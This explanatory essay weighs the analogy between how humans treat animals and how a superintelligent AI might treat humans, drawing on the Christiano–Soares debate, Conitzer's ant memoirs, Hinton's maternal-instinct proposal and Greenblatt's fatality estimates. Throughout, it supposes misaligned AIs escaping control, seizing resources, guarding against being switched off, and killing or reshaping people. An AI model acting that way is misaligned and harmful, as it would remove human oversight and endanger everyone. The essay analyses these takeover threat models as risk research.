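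In 2026, Harari made a similar point about understanding, as Plant Based News' *Artificial Intelligence* reported. A cow may die because the company that owns it went bankrupt after a change in bond prices, and nobody could explain this to the cow. He said that in ten years people could be in the cow's position, living under a financial system that AIs had made too complex for any human to follow.

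Soares told the podcaster Jim Rutt that the "intelligence" in artificial intelligence is what separates humans from mice, rather than what separates nerds from jocks. In a 2026 television interview, which the campaign group Rise for Animals quotes in *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026), he described an AI "treating humans like we treat any other animal", using up critical resources until humans could no longer live on the planet. One of the presenters compared this to finding an ant in the kitchen, killing it and putting down poison to keep others away. This differs from Hawking's anthill because the person with the poison is killing ants on purpose.

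According to Rzeczpospolita's *Przestał odkładać na emeryturę ze strachu przed AI*, Soares also says that AI needs people to supply its electricity and chips only until it can run an automated economy without them. Working horses were in much the same position before the car and the tractor. Soares himself mentions horses to warn against complacency. In an interview that Sözcü's *Google mühendisi '10 yıl içinde hepimiz öleceğiz' diyerek kehanetini açıkladı* describes, he imagined a group of horses watching the first cars and listing everything a car couldn't do yet.

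### What people have done to animals

People harm wild animals mostly because they want the places where the animals live. In 2019 IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, estimated that about a million species of animals and plants face extinction, many within decades. People had significantly altered three-quarters of the land surface and were using more than a third of it for crops or livestock. Pedro Jaureguiberry and colleagues (2022) compared the causes of recent losses and found that changes in land and sea use had done the most harm, followed by hunting, fishing and other direct exploitation. By October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature had assessed 172,620 species and classed 48,646 of them (28%) as threatened. Biologists don't choose species for assessment at random, so the figure for all species could be quite different.

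This kind of harm, displacement, requires no hostility. A company that clears forest to plant oil palms wants to sell palm oil, and it would clear the same forest even if no orangutans lived there. But displacement is seldom the only cause of harm. Maria Voigt and colleagues (2018) estimated that Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. Numbers fell fastest where companies had cleared the forest, but most of the lost animals had lived in areas that were still forested, which suggests that people were killing them. Gorillas also suffer from hunting for meat, Ebola and the loss of forest.

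People harm farmed animals by using them. Slaughterhouses killed more than 80 billion land animals in 2023, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and over 75 billion of these were chickens. Fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019, by the estimate of Alison Mood and colleagues (2023). Lior Greenspoon and colleagues (2023) worked out how much all the world's mammals weigh:

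| Mammals | Combined mass (million tonnes) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock and other domesticated mammals | 630 | 58% |
| Humans | 390 | 36% |
| Wild mammals in the sea | 40 | 4% |
| Wild mammals on land | 20 | 2% |

The same group later reconstructed the figures back to 1850, when wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Since then the mass of wild mammals has fallen by more than half, and that of humans and their domesticated mammals has grown about fivefold.

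Chickens are in no danger of extinction, because people want so many of them, but breeders shape them for human purposes. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed. At eight weeks the older type weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2. Birds that grow this fast often have leg and heart problems. Hatcheries also kill billions of male chicks of the egg-laying breeds each year, usually within a day of hatching, because the males will never lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth the cost of feed. People can do this without disliking chicks.

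American horses are the clearest example of what happens when people stop needing an animal. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules on its farms in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode have shown that feeding them had taken more than a fifth of the country's harvested cropland. Tractors released most of that land for other uses. The number of horses and mules fell by an average of just under 5% a year. If horses live for about twenty years, roughly that share of them dies every year anyway, so numbers could have fallen this fast with hardly any extra killing if owners had stopped breeding them. Instead, owners kept breeding some and sold many others for slaughter. A firm in Illinois began canning horse meat as dog food in 1922. Many farmers were fond of their horses, but that didn't keep horses in farm work. The country now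 has between 6 and 7 million horses, many of them kept for riding and sport.

People also deliberately kill animals that get in their way. Wildlife Services, a branch of the US Department of Agriculture, killed more than 1.4 million animals in 2023. Most were invasive birds such as starlings, but about 68,000 were coyotes. Between 1888 and 1909, the Tasmanian government paid 2,184 bounties for thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for killing sheep. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936.

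Hostility played a part in some of these killings. Theodore Roosevelt called the wolf "the beast of waste and desolation", and many ranchers hated wolves. But the hatred came largely from the loss of livestock, and people can wipe out an animal without hating it. American scientists eliminated the screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living cattle, from the United States by breeding flies in factories, sterilising them with radiation and releasing them to mate with wild ones. By the early 2000s the programme had also cleared the fly from Mexico and Central America, though it has since returned to much of that region. Ranchers may well have loathed the screwworm, but the method did not depend on anyone hating it.

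### Two readings of the analogy

Put as an argument, the comparison runs as follows:

1. Humans are far more capable than other animals.
2. Because of this, what becomes of other animals depends largely on what humans do.
3. Humans have done great harm to many animals, mostly without hating them.
4. A superintelligence would be to humans roughly what humans are to other animals.
5. So what becomes of humans would depend largely on what the superintelligence did.
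6. It would probably do them great harm.

The analogy has a weak reading, which stops at step 5 and concerns who decides, and a strong reading, which adds the prediction that the decision will be bad. Russell's gorilla problem depends only on the weak reading. Soares's remark about treating humans like any other animal is an example of the strong one.

The animal record supports the weak reading well, with some exceptions. Small, scattered or fast-breeding animals can hold out for a long time against a much cleverer opponent. Humans have never got rid of rats, for example. In 1932 the Australian army sent soldiers with two machine guns against about 20,000 emus that were eating wheat in Western Australia. Their commander claimed 986 kills for 9,860 rounds of ammunition, but the emus kept eating the wheat. The farmers did better later, when hunters collected more than 57,000 government bounties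 on emus in six months of 1934.

Intelligence also took a long time to give humans this power. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time gorillas had little to fear from it. Humans became dangerous to other species as they grew more numerous and passed on tools and knowledge, though many researchers think hunters with stone-tipped weapons had already helped wipe out mammoths and other large animals. So a machine would need time, equipment and knowledge as well as intelligence to become powerful. But developers train AI systems on what people have written, so a new system doesn't have to accumulate knowledge from nothing as early humans did. It can also copy itself faster than any animal can breed.

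Russell said on the Mindscape podcast that it is hard to find cases in nature of a less powerful species having power over a more powerful one. Parasites may be an exception. One fungus makes an ant climb a plant and clamp its jaws on a leaf, where the ant dies in a good position for the fungus to spread its spores. Hinton's exception is a baby, which controls its mother because she can't bear to hear it cry. The fungus and the baby both affect what the stronger party does or wants, which is also what developers try to do when they train an AI. But the baby's example doesn't refute the weak reading, because the baby's fate still depends on its mother. A baby whose mother cares about it does well, and Hinton conceded when his host objected that a baby whose mother doesn't is in danger.

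The weak reading is therefore of little use for predicting what would happen. According to Information Matters, mountain gorillas nearly died out in the 1980s, and about 1,000 are alive now because people decided to protect them. Their decline and their recovery both fit the claim that humans decide what becomes of gorillas. The strong reading depends largely on why humans harm some animals and leave others alone.

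Chris Darimont and colleagues (2023) found that people hunt, catch or trade about a third of all vertebrate species. People have little direct use for the rest, and some animals, such as gulls and pigeons, do very well in cities. An animal is in most danger when it lives on land that people want, is worth something dead or captive, or interferes with their activities. By this standard, a superintelligent AI would put humans in danger, because they occupy much of the best land, run the power stations and chip factories, and could switch the AI off or build a rival to it, whereas ants pose no such threat to us. An AI with open-ended aims might therefore have reason to treat people as ranchers treated wolves, even if it felt nothing about them. An AI with modest aims might be as indifferent to people as we are to most deep-sea worms, and do them as little harm.

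### Is the analogy itself a projection?

All the evidence for the strong reading comes from one species, humans. Billions of people have eaten chickens and cleared forests, but they share the same evolved appetites, so they aren't independent cases. A defender of the projection argument can fairly say that predicting a machine's conduct from this record repeats the mistake of predicting it from human wars and ambition.

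A biologist put a similar objection to Hawking in the same Reddit session. The biologist wrote that species compete for resources because billions of years of selection have favoured whatever reproduces most, and that there is no reason to suppose an AI would be interested in reproducing. In the answer that Tegmark quotes, Hawking agreed that people should resist the temptation to anthropomorphise, and that a designed AI could in principle have any goals. He then turned to Omohundro's argument that survival and resources help with almost any goal. This argument doesn't mention animals, and Hawking didn't cite more of them to defend the analogy.

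Organisms very unlike humans also do enormous damage in pursuit of resources. Over two billion years ago, bacteria that lived on sunlight began to fill the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. The brown tree snake reached Guam in the 1940s, probably in military cargo, and wiped out nearly all the native forest birds. The bacteria had no psychology, so displacement doesn't require anything specifically human. But this only partly answers the biologist, because natural selection had shaped both the bacteria and the snake to multiply, and we can't learn from any animal what a machine without that history would want.

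The analogy works better as a counterexample than as a forecast. Dams, palm plantations and hatcheries show that a powerful agent can ruin the lives of weaker ones without hating them. One real case is enough to establish this, whatever the psychology behind it. Predicting what a superintelligence will do requires a further argument about its goals.

Removing human psychology from the comparison removes a restraint on harm as well as some motives for it. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess at why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, they suggest, and did so by using their own brains as a model, so imagining another person's pain came to hurt a little. If so, empathy is a by-product of how one kind of brain evolved, and a machine might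 have none. People have some empathy with animals and still kill over 80 billion of them a year, so a machine without empathy might behave even worse. But it would also lack the taste for meat, the pleasure in hunting and the rancher's hatred of wolves. Without these motives nobody would farm chickens, but animals would still be harmed as a side effect of other goals, as when a valley is flooded to generate electricity.

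Expecting an AI to be especially kind to humans is open to the same charge. Russell asked on Mindscape why an AI should decide to benefit humans rather than Antarctic krill, which are far more numerous, or bacteria. He was attacking the view, which he attributed to Pinker and Mitchell, that enough intelligence would make a machine act for the good of humans. The attribution is unfair to Pinker, who separates intelligence from goals, but the question is a good one for anyone who does hold that view.

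### Would a machine need what people have?

Humans displace animals mainly because they need food, and growing it takes a great deal of land. An AI instead needs electricity, chips and somewhere to put them, which at present take up very little space. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's consumption. A solar farm in a sunny place might produce 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night. At that rate, about 4,700 square kilometres of solar panels, or 0.003% of the Earth's land, could power every data centre in the world.

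If demand keeps doubling, the area needed would grow from 4,700 square kilometres to all the Earth's land in 15 doublings, and about half the land would still be free just before the last one. At one doubling every three years, this would take 45 years, and people would have plenty of warning. A machine economy that could double every month would take 15 months. The difference between human and machine needs is therefore reassuring if a machine's demands level off, but not if it has an open-ended goal and the means to keep building. We can't learn from the history of farming whether it would keep building.

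A machine's different needs could make it more harmful to humans than humans are to wild animals. People who care nothing for wild animals still want breathable air, drinkable water and summers warm enough for crops but not too hot or dry, and animals benefit from this by accident. A machine would not need breathable air or drinkable water. Oxygen and moisture corrode metal, so it might prefer less of both.

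The comparison is weakest for farming. Rise for Animals warns of "human farming", in which AI breeds and uses people as people use livestock. But farmers keep animals because they can't get the same products more cheaply without them. A fit labourer can deliver about 75 watts of physical work through an eight-hour day, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours. An electric motor does the same work for about ten cents' worth of electricity and needs no food, sleep or housing. A superintelligence would by definition have little use for human thinking either. It might want some people for experiments, or as a record of how its makers lived, but neither would require farming people on the scale of the chicken industry.

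The horse is a closer match, because the danger to horses came from losing their usefulness. If Soares is right that AI depends on people only while they supply its power and chips, that dependence protects people only while it lasts. An important difference is that horses declined because their owners decided how many to breed, while humans decide for themselves whether to have children, own the land, and can pass laws to share out what machines produce. Unemployed people would be in the position of unwanted horses only if they had also lost control of food, property and government. The gorilla problem is whether people could keep that control alongside more capable machines.

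### If ants had designed us

Gorillas had no say in what humans would be like, whereas AI developers can at least try to choose an AI's goals, test early versions and keep an off switch. This is the biggest difference between the two cases, and it seems to favour people. Russell writes that the gorillas' ancestors created the human line "accidentally", but gorillas and humans descend from the same ancestor, so neither created the other.

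In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer considers how much it would help animals to have designed us. He imagines that ants had somehow been able to design humans to serve them, and writes seven short memoirs by the humans who might have resulted. He assumes throughout that the ants' method works, and asks whether they would be satisfied with the humans they got.

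In the first memoir, the ants have given humans the tasks that ants understand. The humans build bridges and spear anteaters, but they never develop science, so when a disease strikes they don't know what to do and keep working while the colonies die. In the second memoir, humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms, release them beside the colonies and spear them, usually before they have eaten many ants. This resembles familiar stories about machines that follow the wrong objective, except that the ants couldn't have foreseen the farms and nobody could explain the farms to them afterward.

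The next three groups of humans may study the world but may not act freely on what they learn. The first identifies a deadly fungus but may only continue its old tasks. The second may only give the ants information, and finds that ants can learn where food is but can't understand infection. The third may only do things that ants would recognise, so it leads infected ants away from the nest but can't make an antifungal drug. In all three cases the fungus spreads and colonies die.

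The results are stranger when humans face looser limits. In the sixth memoir, humans may do anything except change the anthill, which is sacred. They fill Mars and other planets with laboratories devoted to the safety of ants, who stay on Earth and don't know what a planet is. The ants might have liked to live on other planets, but that would have meant altering the anthill. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences debates what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand, though no ant can tell the council whether it is right. The council decides to send some ants away at nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop at an accelerated pace.

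Conitzer concludes that many current ideas for aligning AI would fall short if AI were as far above people as people are above ants. But in the memoirs, only the anteater farms clearly leave the ants worse off than if humans had never existed. The fungus would have killed the colonies without humans too, so the cautious humans mostly fail to help. Successful design would therefore turn most of the catastrophes in the strong reading into missed opportunities, and Conitzer allows that people might settle for some of these outcomes.

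How far the story applies to people also depends on how much more intelligent the machine is. A person can follow an explanation of infection, and could presumably follow many of a machine's explanations if it gave them. Conitzer considers whether a superintelligence might be only somewhat beyond the best human experts, so that people could still give useful input with enough time and help. He doubts it, because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be close to the limit of possible intelligence, and because physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. But he thinks many alignment researchers have more modest machines in mind, such as one that is much faster than people, or much better at engineering without understanding everything better. We can learn little from the ants about how to control machines like these.

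Conitzer acknowledges that the analogy is "very much broken" in one respect, since humans and ants both evolved, while people make AI. He sets this aside because he is interested in what alignment would look like, not how to achieve it. But the difference matters a good deal for the dispute about harm. A language model starts with an enormous amount of human writing, and so with human concepts of disease, consent and death, whether or not it also takes on human motives, whereas humans had no ant writing to learn from. On the other hand, the ants in the memoirs got exactly the humans they had specified. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that developers can get exactly the AI they specify with current methods, and no real animal has ever tried to specify what humans would be like.

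## Humans protect some animals, so would an AI spare humans?

Mountain gorillas survive partly because people decided to protect them, and many American horses are alive because people enjoy keeping them. An AI that had taken control of the world might spare humans for similar reasons. In 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that sparing humans would require so little of a superintelligence that even a very small preference for humans to survive or get what they want could be enough for it to do so. He was replying to Nate Soares, who doubted that an AI would have even that small a preference.

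### Soares's case

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) addresses people who accept that an AI might be indifferent to humans but expect it to leave them alone. Soares begins by estimating, from memory, that living things in a square metre of the biosphere store about ten times the energy that sunlight brings to that area in a day. This is roughly right for land, where an average square metre holds about 6 kilograms of dry plant matter. Burning it would release about 100 megajoules, compared with about 15 from an average day's sunshine.

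Burning everything alive on Earth would release only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 50 microseconds. But Soares points out that an indifferent AI could use both energy sources. It would burn the biosphere if doing so yielded more energy than it used up. It could also surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would freeze the Earth.

Soares adds that killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Carl Shulman disagreed in the comments. He reckoned that assigning several superintelligent guards to every human wouldn't cost much compared with feeding the human.

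Soares argues that people haven't wiped out cows because they can't yet turn the material in a cow into anything more useful to them, and that herds may collapse if laboratories learn to grow meat. In his view, an AI would trade with humans only until it could take them apart and build better trading partners. He accepts that some horses outlasted their usefulness because people are fond of them, and that an AI wouldn't kill humans if it enjoyed having them around. But he thinks getting an AI to care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole.

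### What sparing humans would cost

Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, replied that Soares should give numbers. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, and that the AI would mostly gain time. Building factories as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill a lot of people, while keeping the Earth livable might delay the AI by about a month.

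A month's delay matters to a very ambitious AI because the universe is expanding, which puts more galaxies out of reach every year. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the yearly loss at about one part in five billion. The loss over a month would then be about one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

An AI would give up more by leaving Earth its sunlight. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with an area of π*r*², where *r* is Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. By the time the Sun's light reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*², where *d* is Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. Earth's share of the light is therefore (*r*/(2*d*))², or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

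For comparison, the last column of this table applies each share to a world economy of $100 trillion a year, slightly smaller than today's.

| What the AI gives up | Share lost | The same share of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output | $45,000 |
| A month's delay | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable galaxies | $1,700 |
| Christiano's lowest estimate | 10⁻¹² of all resources | $100 |
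| 100 watts for each of eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output | 20 cents |

These figures are minimums. Light reaches Earth from the whole face of the Sun, so collectors closer to the Sun would have to leave a gap far wider than Earth, though collectors farther out could catch the light that missed Earth. Growing food also wastes most of the energy that goes into it. Even with these losses, the figures remain very small.

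Suppose an AI values human survival as much as it values a fraction *w* of all the resources it could ever have, and sparing humans would mean giving up a fraction *c*. It spares them if *w* is greater than *c*. If *w* were one billionth, it would accept every loss in the table, but if *w* were exactly zero, it wouldn't give up even the 20 cents. Christiano therefore called slight preferences for or against humans the crux of the question, and complained that Soares hadn't addressed them. Soares replied that he had only meant to show what a completely indifferent AI would do, and added a note to the post saying so.

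People easily pass Christiano's test. He pointed out that most societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on helping aliens, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Andrew Deutz and colleagues (2020) estimated that the world spent at least $124 billion a year on protecting biodiversity, about 0.14% of its output and more than a billion times Christiano's trillionth. But slight care protects animals only when it doesn't conflict with something people want more. Deutz and colleagues also found that governments paid at least $274 billion a year in farming, fishing and forestry subsidies that harmed biodiversity.

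### The billionaire's $77

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) attacks a cruder argument, popular among enthusiasts for faster AI development, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, and $77 is the same fraction of that fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Yet Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford to. Even if he handed out $77 at random until he was bankrupt, he could pay for only about 2.2 billion things, and there are many more things than that to spend $77 on. He could buy a $77 biscuit if he wanted one, but in Yudkowsky's view the purchase would depend almost entirely on his wanting it and very little on his having $170 billion.

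Readers objected that Arnault does give money away. His family and company, for example, pledged €200 million to restore Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire. This supports both sides, because he gave a great deal, but to a building he valued rather than to whoever asked. One reader added that people asking an AI for sunlight only want to keep something they already have, which even a stingy person might allow.

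Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires at least one AI that wants all the sunlight it can get, rather than a few gigawatts. He expects such an AI because a company whose AI escaped, used only a little solar power and left people alone would consider that AI a failure and build another.

Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system wouldn't protect people from an AI that doesn't care about them. But Christiano's argument assumes an AI that cares about them slightly. Yudkowsky's post doesn't address that argument, as another reader complained.

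### Where slight care might come from

Christiano and Soares argued about this at more length in a second discussion in 2023. Christiano understood Soares and Yudkowsky to believe that an AI would very probably devote less than a trillionth of its resources to what weaker creatures want. He estimated that humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, devote more than a millionth. He thought it odd to be so confident that AI would be a million times less kind.

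Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents, such as the fact that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano replied that a long list of accidents makes kindness look less exceptional, since a different kind of mind would have accidents of its own. He also expected advanced minds to have messy collections of preferences, which would give kindness more chances to appear.

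The probability that an AI would have at least one kind preference depends heavily on whether the chances of each preference being kind are independent. Suppose an AI ends up with 1,000 preferences, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a single feature of the AI's training makes either all of them kind or none, the probability is only 0.1%. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Christiano's argument is therefore a good reason not to be nearly certain that an AI would care nothing for humans, but it doesn't establish that an AI would care.

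The same messiness could also produce unpleasant preferences. Another participant asked why an AI with a trillionth part kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part enjoyment of its enemies' suffering. Christiano answered that training should rarely produce spite, because spite would bring an AI little benefit during training. But he accepted that an AI might want things for humans that they wouldn't want for themselves.

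An AI could also spare humans in the hope of a reward. Christiano suggested that a civilisation that had kept control of its AIs could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has defeated its makers. The civilisation could then reward the AI if it treated its makers kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a small reason to behave well. Soares thought an AI might plausibly record people's brains and sell the records to aliens, though he noted that most people would regard this as dying.

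### Kept, but changed

An AI that cared slightly about humans might save the species without giving people a life they would choose. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that conservationists favour the animals they find attractive. People campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog went extinct with little public notice. Many people would gladly exterminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

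People might also want to alter some of the species they preserved. With good enough technology, they could make screwworm maggots inject an anaesthetic before eating into a living animal, or make the flies lay their eggs in plants, and few people would object on the screwworm's behalf. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might find some human states of mind as abhorrent as people find the way screwworms feed, and might breed humans without loneliness, or without music.

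People alter even the animals they love to suit their own preferences. Owners feed French bulldogs, take them to the vet and grieve when they die. But breeders gave these dogs flat faces because buyers liked the look, so many of them struggle to breathe. Owners also decide whether their dogs breed. A person kept as an AI's pet could likewise be comfortable but have no say in what later generations of humans were like.

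Christiano thinks this gets human care wrong. He argued that people care a little about whether actual cows get what the cows want, not just whether there are cow-shaped objects in fields, and that they try not to do things the cows would find crazy if they understood them. If a normal person tries to help a creature and it plainly hates the help, they try something else. Humans could tell an AI that they didn't want to die or be rewired, which a screwworm can't do.

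Soares answered that most of the many ways to satisfy someone's preferences would go badly. An AI might grant people's wishes one at a time until they ended up in a situation they would never have agreed to. He compared this to giving a teenager with a foolish philosophy the power to commit to it permanently. He also doubted that humans would simply give a young alien species what it wanted, because they would be tempted to teach it the meaning of friendship first. Christiano replied that respecting a creature's preferences usually includes leaving it some freedom, and that avoiding killing it doesn't require a perfect theory of its wishes.

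Christiano is probably right that an AI that cared about what people want would not kill them by mistake. But history gives Soares some support, since people have harmed others in the name of helping them, even when those others could object. Canadian officials, for example, said that residential schools were for Indigenous children's good. From the nineteenth century until the 1990s, the schools took in about 150,000 of these children, often against their parents' wishes, and punished many for speaking their own languages.

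The discussion made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them. He said that Christiano's argument supported at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of this.

### Would people be useful?

An AI with no affection for humans might still spare them if they had something to trade. Skeptics often reply that humans don't trade with ants. Grace argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023) that humans would do so if they could talk to them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops or look for leaks behind walls, and humans can't get these services by force.

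Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace raises the payment to $5 to draw the ants away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass in about three weeks, or around 70 grams a day. Grace guesses that this is more than the weight of the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour.

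People can't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them, but an AI could talk to humans. Even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way, which saves the stronger party the trouble of killing it. Grace concedes that AI may eventually do everything humans can. Humans would then be less useful to an AI than ants would be to humans if humans and ants could talk to each other.

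Economists' standard reply to worries of this kind is the law of comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky illustrates with two invented countries. Freedonia makes 10 hot dogs in 6 hours and 15 buns in 4. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and makes its own, Freedonians work 26 hours and Sylvanians 50. If Freedonia instead makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, the hours fall to 25 and 45, so both countries gain even though Freedonia is faster at making both goods.

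The law of comparative advantage assumes that both countries go on existing. It doesn't guarantee that the weaker one will earn enough to live on, or that the stronger one wouldn't do better by taking its land. This is why cheap transport didn't save working horses. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. At 10 watts per square metre, solar panels on that land would produce 20 kilowatts, enough for about 20 of today's most powerful AI chips. Once an AI could take the land and had run out of cheaper places for its panels, it would gain from trading with a farmer only if the farmer was worth more to it than those chips.

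The biophysicist Gregory Stock is more optimistic. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (2026), he argues that AI and humans have little to fight over, because machines work best in a cold vacuum and work badly in water. He imagines a fairly dim AI plotting to make humans build it power stations and chip factories while they believe that the machines serve them, and observes that people are already doing all this. He suggests that an AI would have little reason to get rid of servants who are willing and need little in return.

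Stock describes the present arrangement accurately, but his own account of how an AI could remove humans shows why it might not last. The AI would wait a century while people handed over their factories, transport and households to robots, then switch itself off and leave the world in the dark. By then robots could do everything that had made humans useful. A preference for space doesn't protect people either, since collectors in space can block the Sun.

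In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, also from their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a superintelligence's problems. In chess, a human working with a program now plays worse than the program alone. If an AI wanted varied opinions, it could design varied AIs, which would differ more from one another than humans do and use less energy. Usefulness may therefore protect people for a while, perhaps a long while, but it would protect them permanently only if AI never became better than humans at everything that mattered to it.

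### Care like a mother's

Geoffrey Hinton wants AI to care about humans a great deal. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI maternal instincts. He said that trying to keep clever AI agents submissive would fail, and that a baby controlling its mother was a better model. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said.

Hinton was still arguing in Toronto in spring 2026 that developers should make AIs "care more about us than they do about themselves", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. He said that only such AIs could protect people from rogue ones, and described the proposal as the best he could do so far. He had earlier put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20%, and in Toronto he said that "optimistically" it was below 15%.

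A superintelligence might be able to edit its own code, so it could in principle delete its maternal feelings. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that Hinton addressed this problem at the Starmus festival in Tenerife that October. A mother whose baby is crying may long for sleep, he said, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her out of bed, because she knows the baby would suffer without it. This is Bostrom's point that agents tend to preserve their final goals, used here as a reason for hope. The argument holds only if the AI cares to begin with, and cares about the right thing, because it would protect a misdirected instinct just as firmly.

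Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, objects that maternal instinct may not exist in the form Hinton imagines. Many women don't bond with their babies at once, and research suggests that the attachment is often learned over time. This is a fair criticism of the name "maternal instinct", but Hinton's proposal depends only on the fact that many parents care deeply about helpless children. If parents learn to care, that is mildly encouraging for people who hope to train a machine to do the same.

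A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how to give a machine this kind of care. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that researchers have no reliable way to make a superintelligence consistently put human safety first. Natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to shape parental care, and the results are still uneven. For example, a hamster under stress will sometimes eat her young. Good parents also constantly overrule their children. They can justify this partly because the children will grow up and take charge of their own lives, which humans would never do under Hinton's proposal.

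### When slight care is too weak

Care as strong as a mother's would protect people in situations where slight care would not. Christiano thinks an AI takeover could well kill billions of people, but he thinks three other causes are more likely than complete indifference.

He thought the most likely cause was conflict between AIs. If two AIs start with equal resources and each doubles its own every month, one that pauses for a month to protect the Earth ends up with a third of the total instead of half. An AI with no rivals would end up with only about one part in 60 billion less after the same pause. Competition might also eliminate care for humans over time, because AIs that used no resources on humans would grow faster.

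Weak AIs might kill people during the takeover itself. A superintelligence with complete control would need almost no resources to guard against humans, but a less capable system might carry out threats to make governments back down, or find that it couldn't neutralise people without killing them.

Finally, an AI might want something besides resources. It might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or dislike humans, or be impatient. If an AI valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.4% of what it cared about by waiting a month. That is about 250 million times a patient AI's loss, so an impatient AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for humans would not wait.

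Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. Soares guessed that people would die, though he hadn't tried hard to quantify it and wasn't sure he would go above 90%. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote in the comments on Soares's post that a misaligned takeover had a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people, and that in two-thirds of those cases it would kill everyone. He later lowered his estimates to a 40% chance that more than half of people would die and a 20% chance that more than 99% would.

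In autumn 2025, Greenblatt explained his reasoning in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least slight motivation to keep humans alive, either because it cared or because someone else would reward it. He puts the chance that this motivation wouldn't be enough, for reasons such as impatience or competition, at 15 to 20%. That leaves a chance of about 70% that slight motivation exists and works. After some smaller adjustments, he gets these figures for extinction:

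| Cause of extinction | Chance, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| A desire to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| Total, rounded | 25% |

In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected death toll across all cases is therefore about half of everyone alive (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51).

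The conclusion depends almost entirely on the 85% chance that an AI would care about humans at least a little. One reader found the argument's structure reasonable but put this chance at no more than 10 to 15%. At 12.5%, the chance that an AI cares slightly and spares humans as a result falls to about 10%, and industrial expansion would probably kill nearly everyone. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and no experiment on a superintelligence exists to show which figure is closer.

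All these estimates assume that an AI has already taken over, while Christiano's warnings in 2026 are mostly about whether one will. In September, the month he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In a statement quoted in Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he said he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and that "most people" could die as a result.

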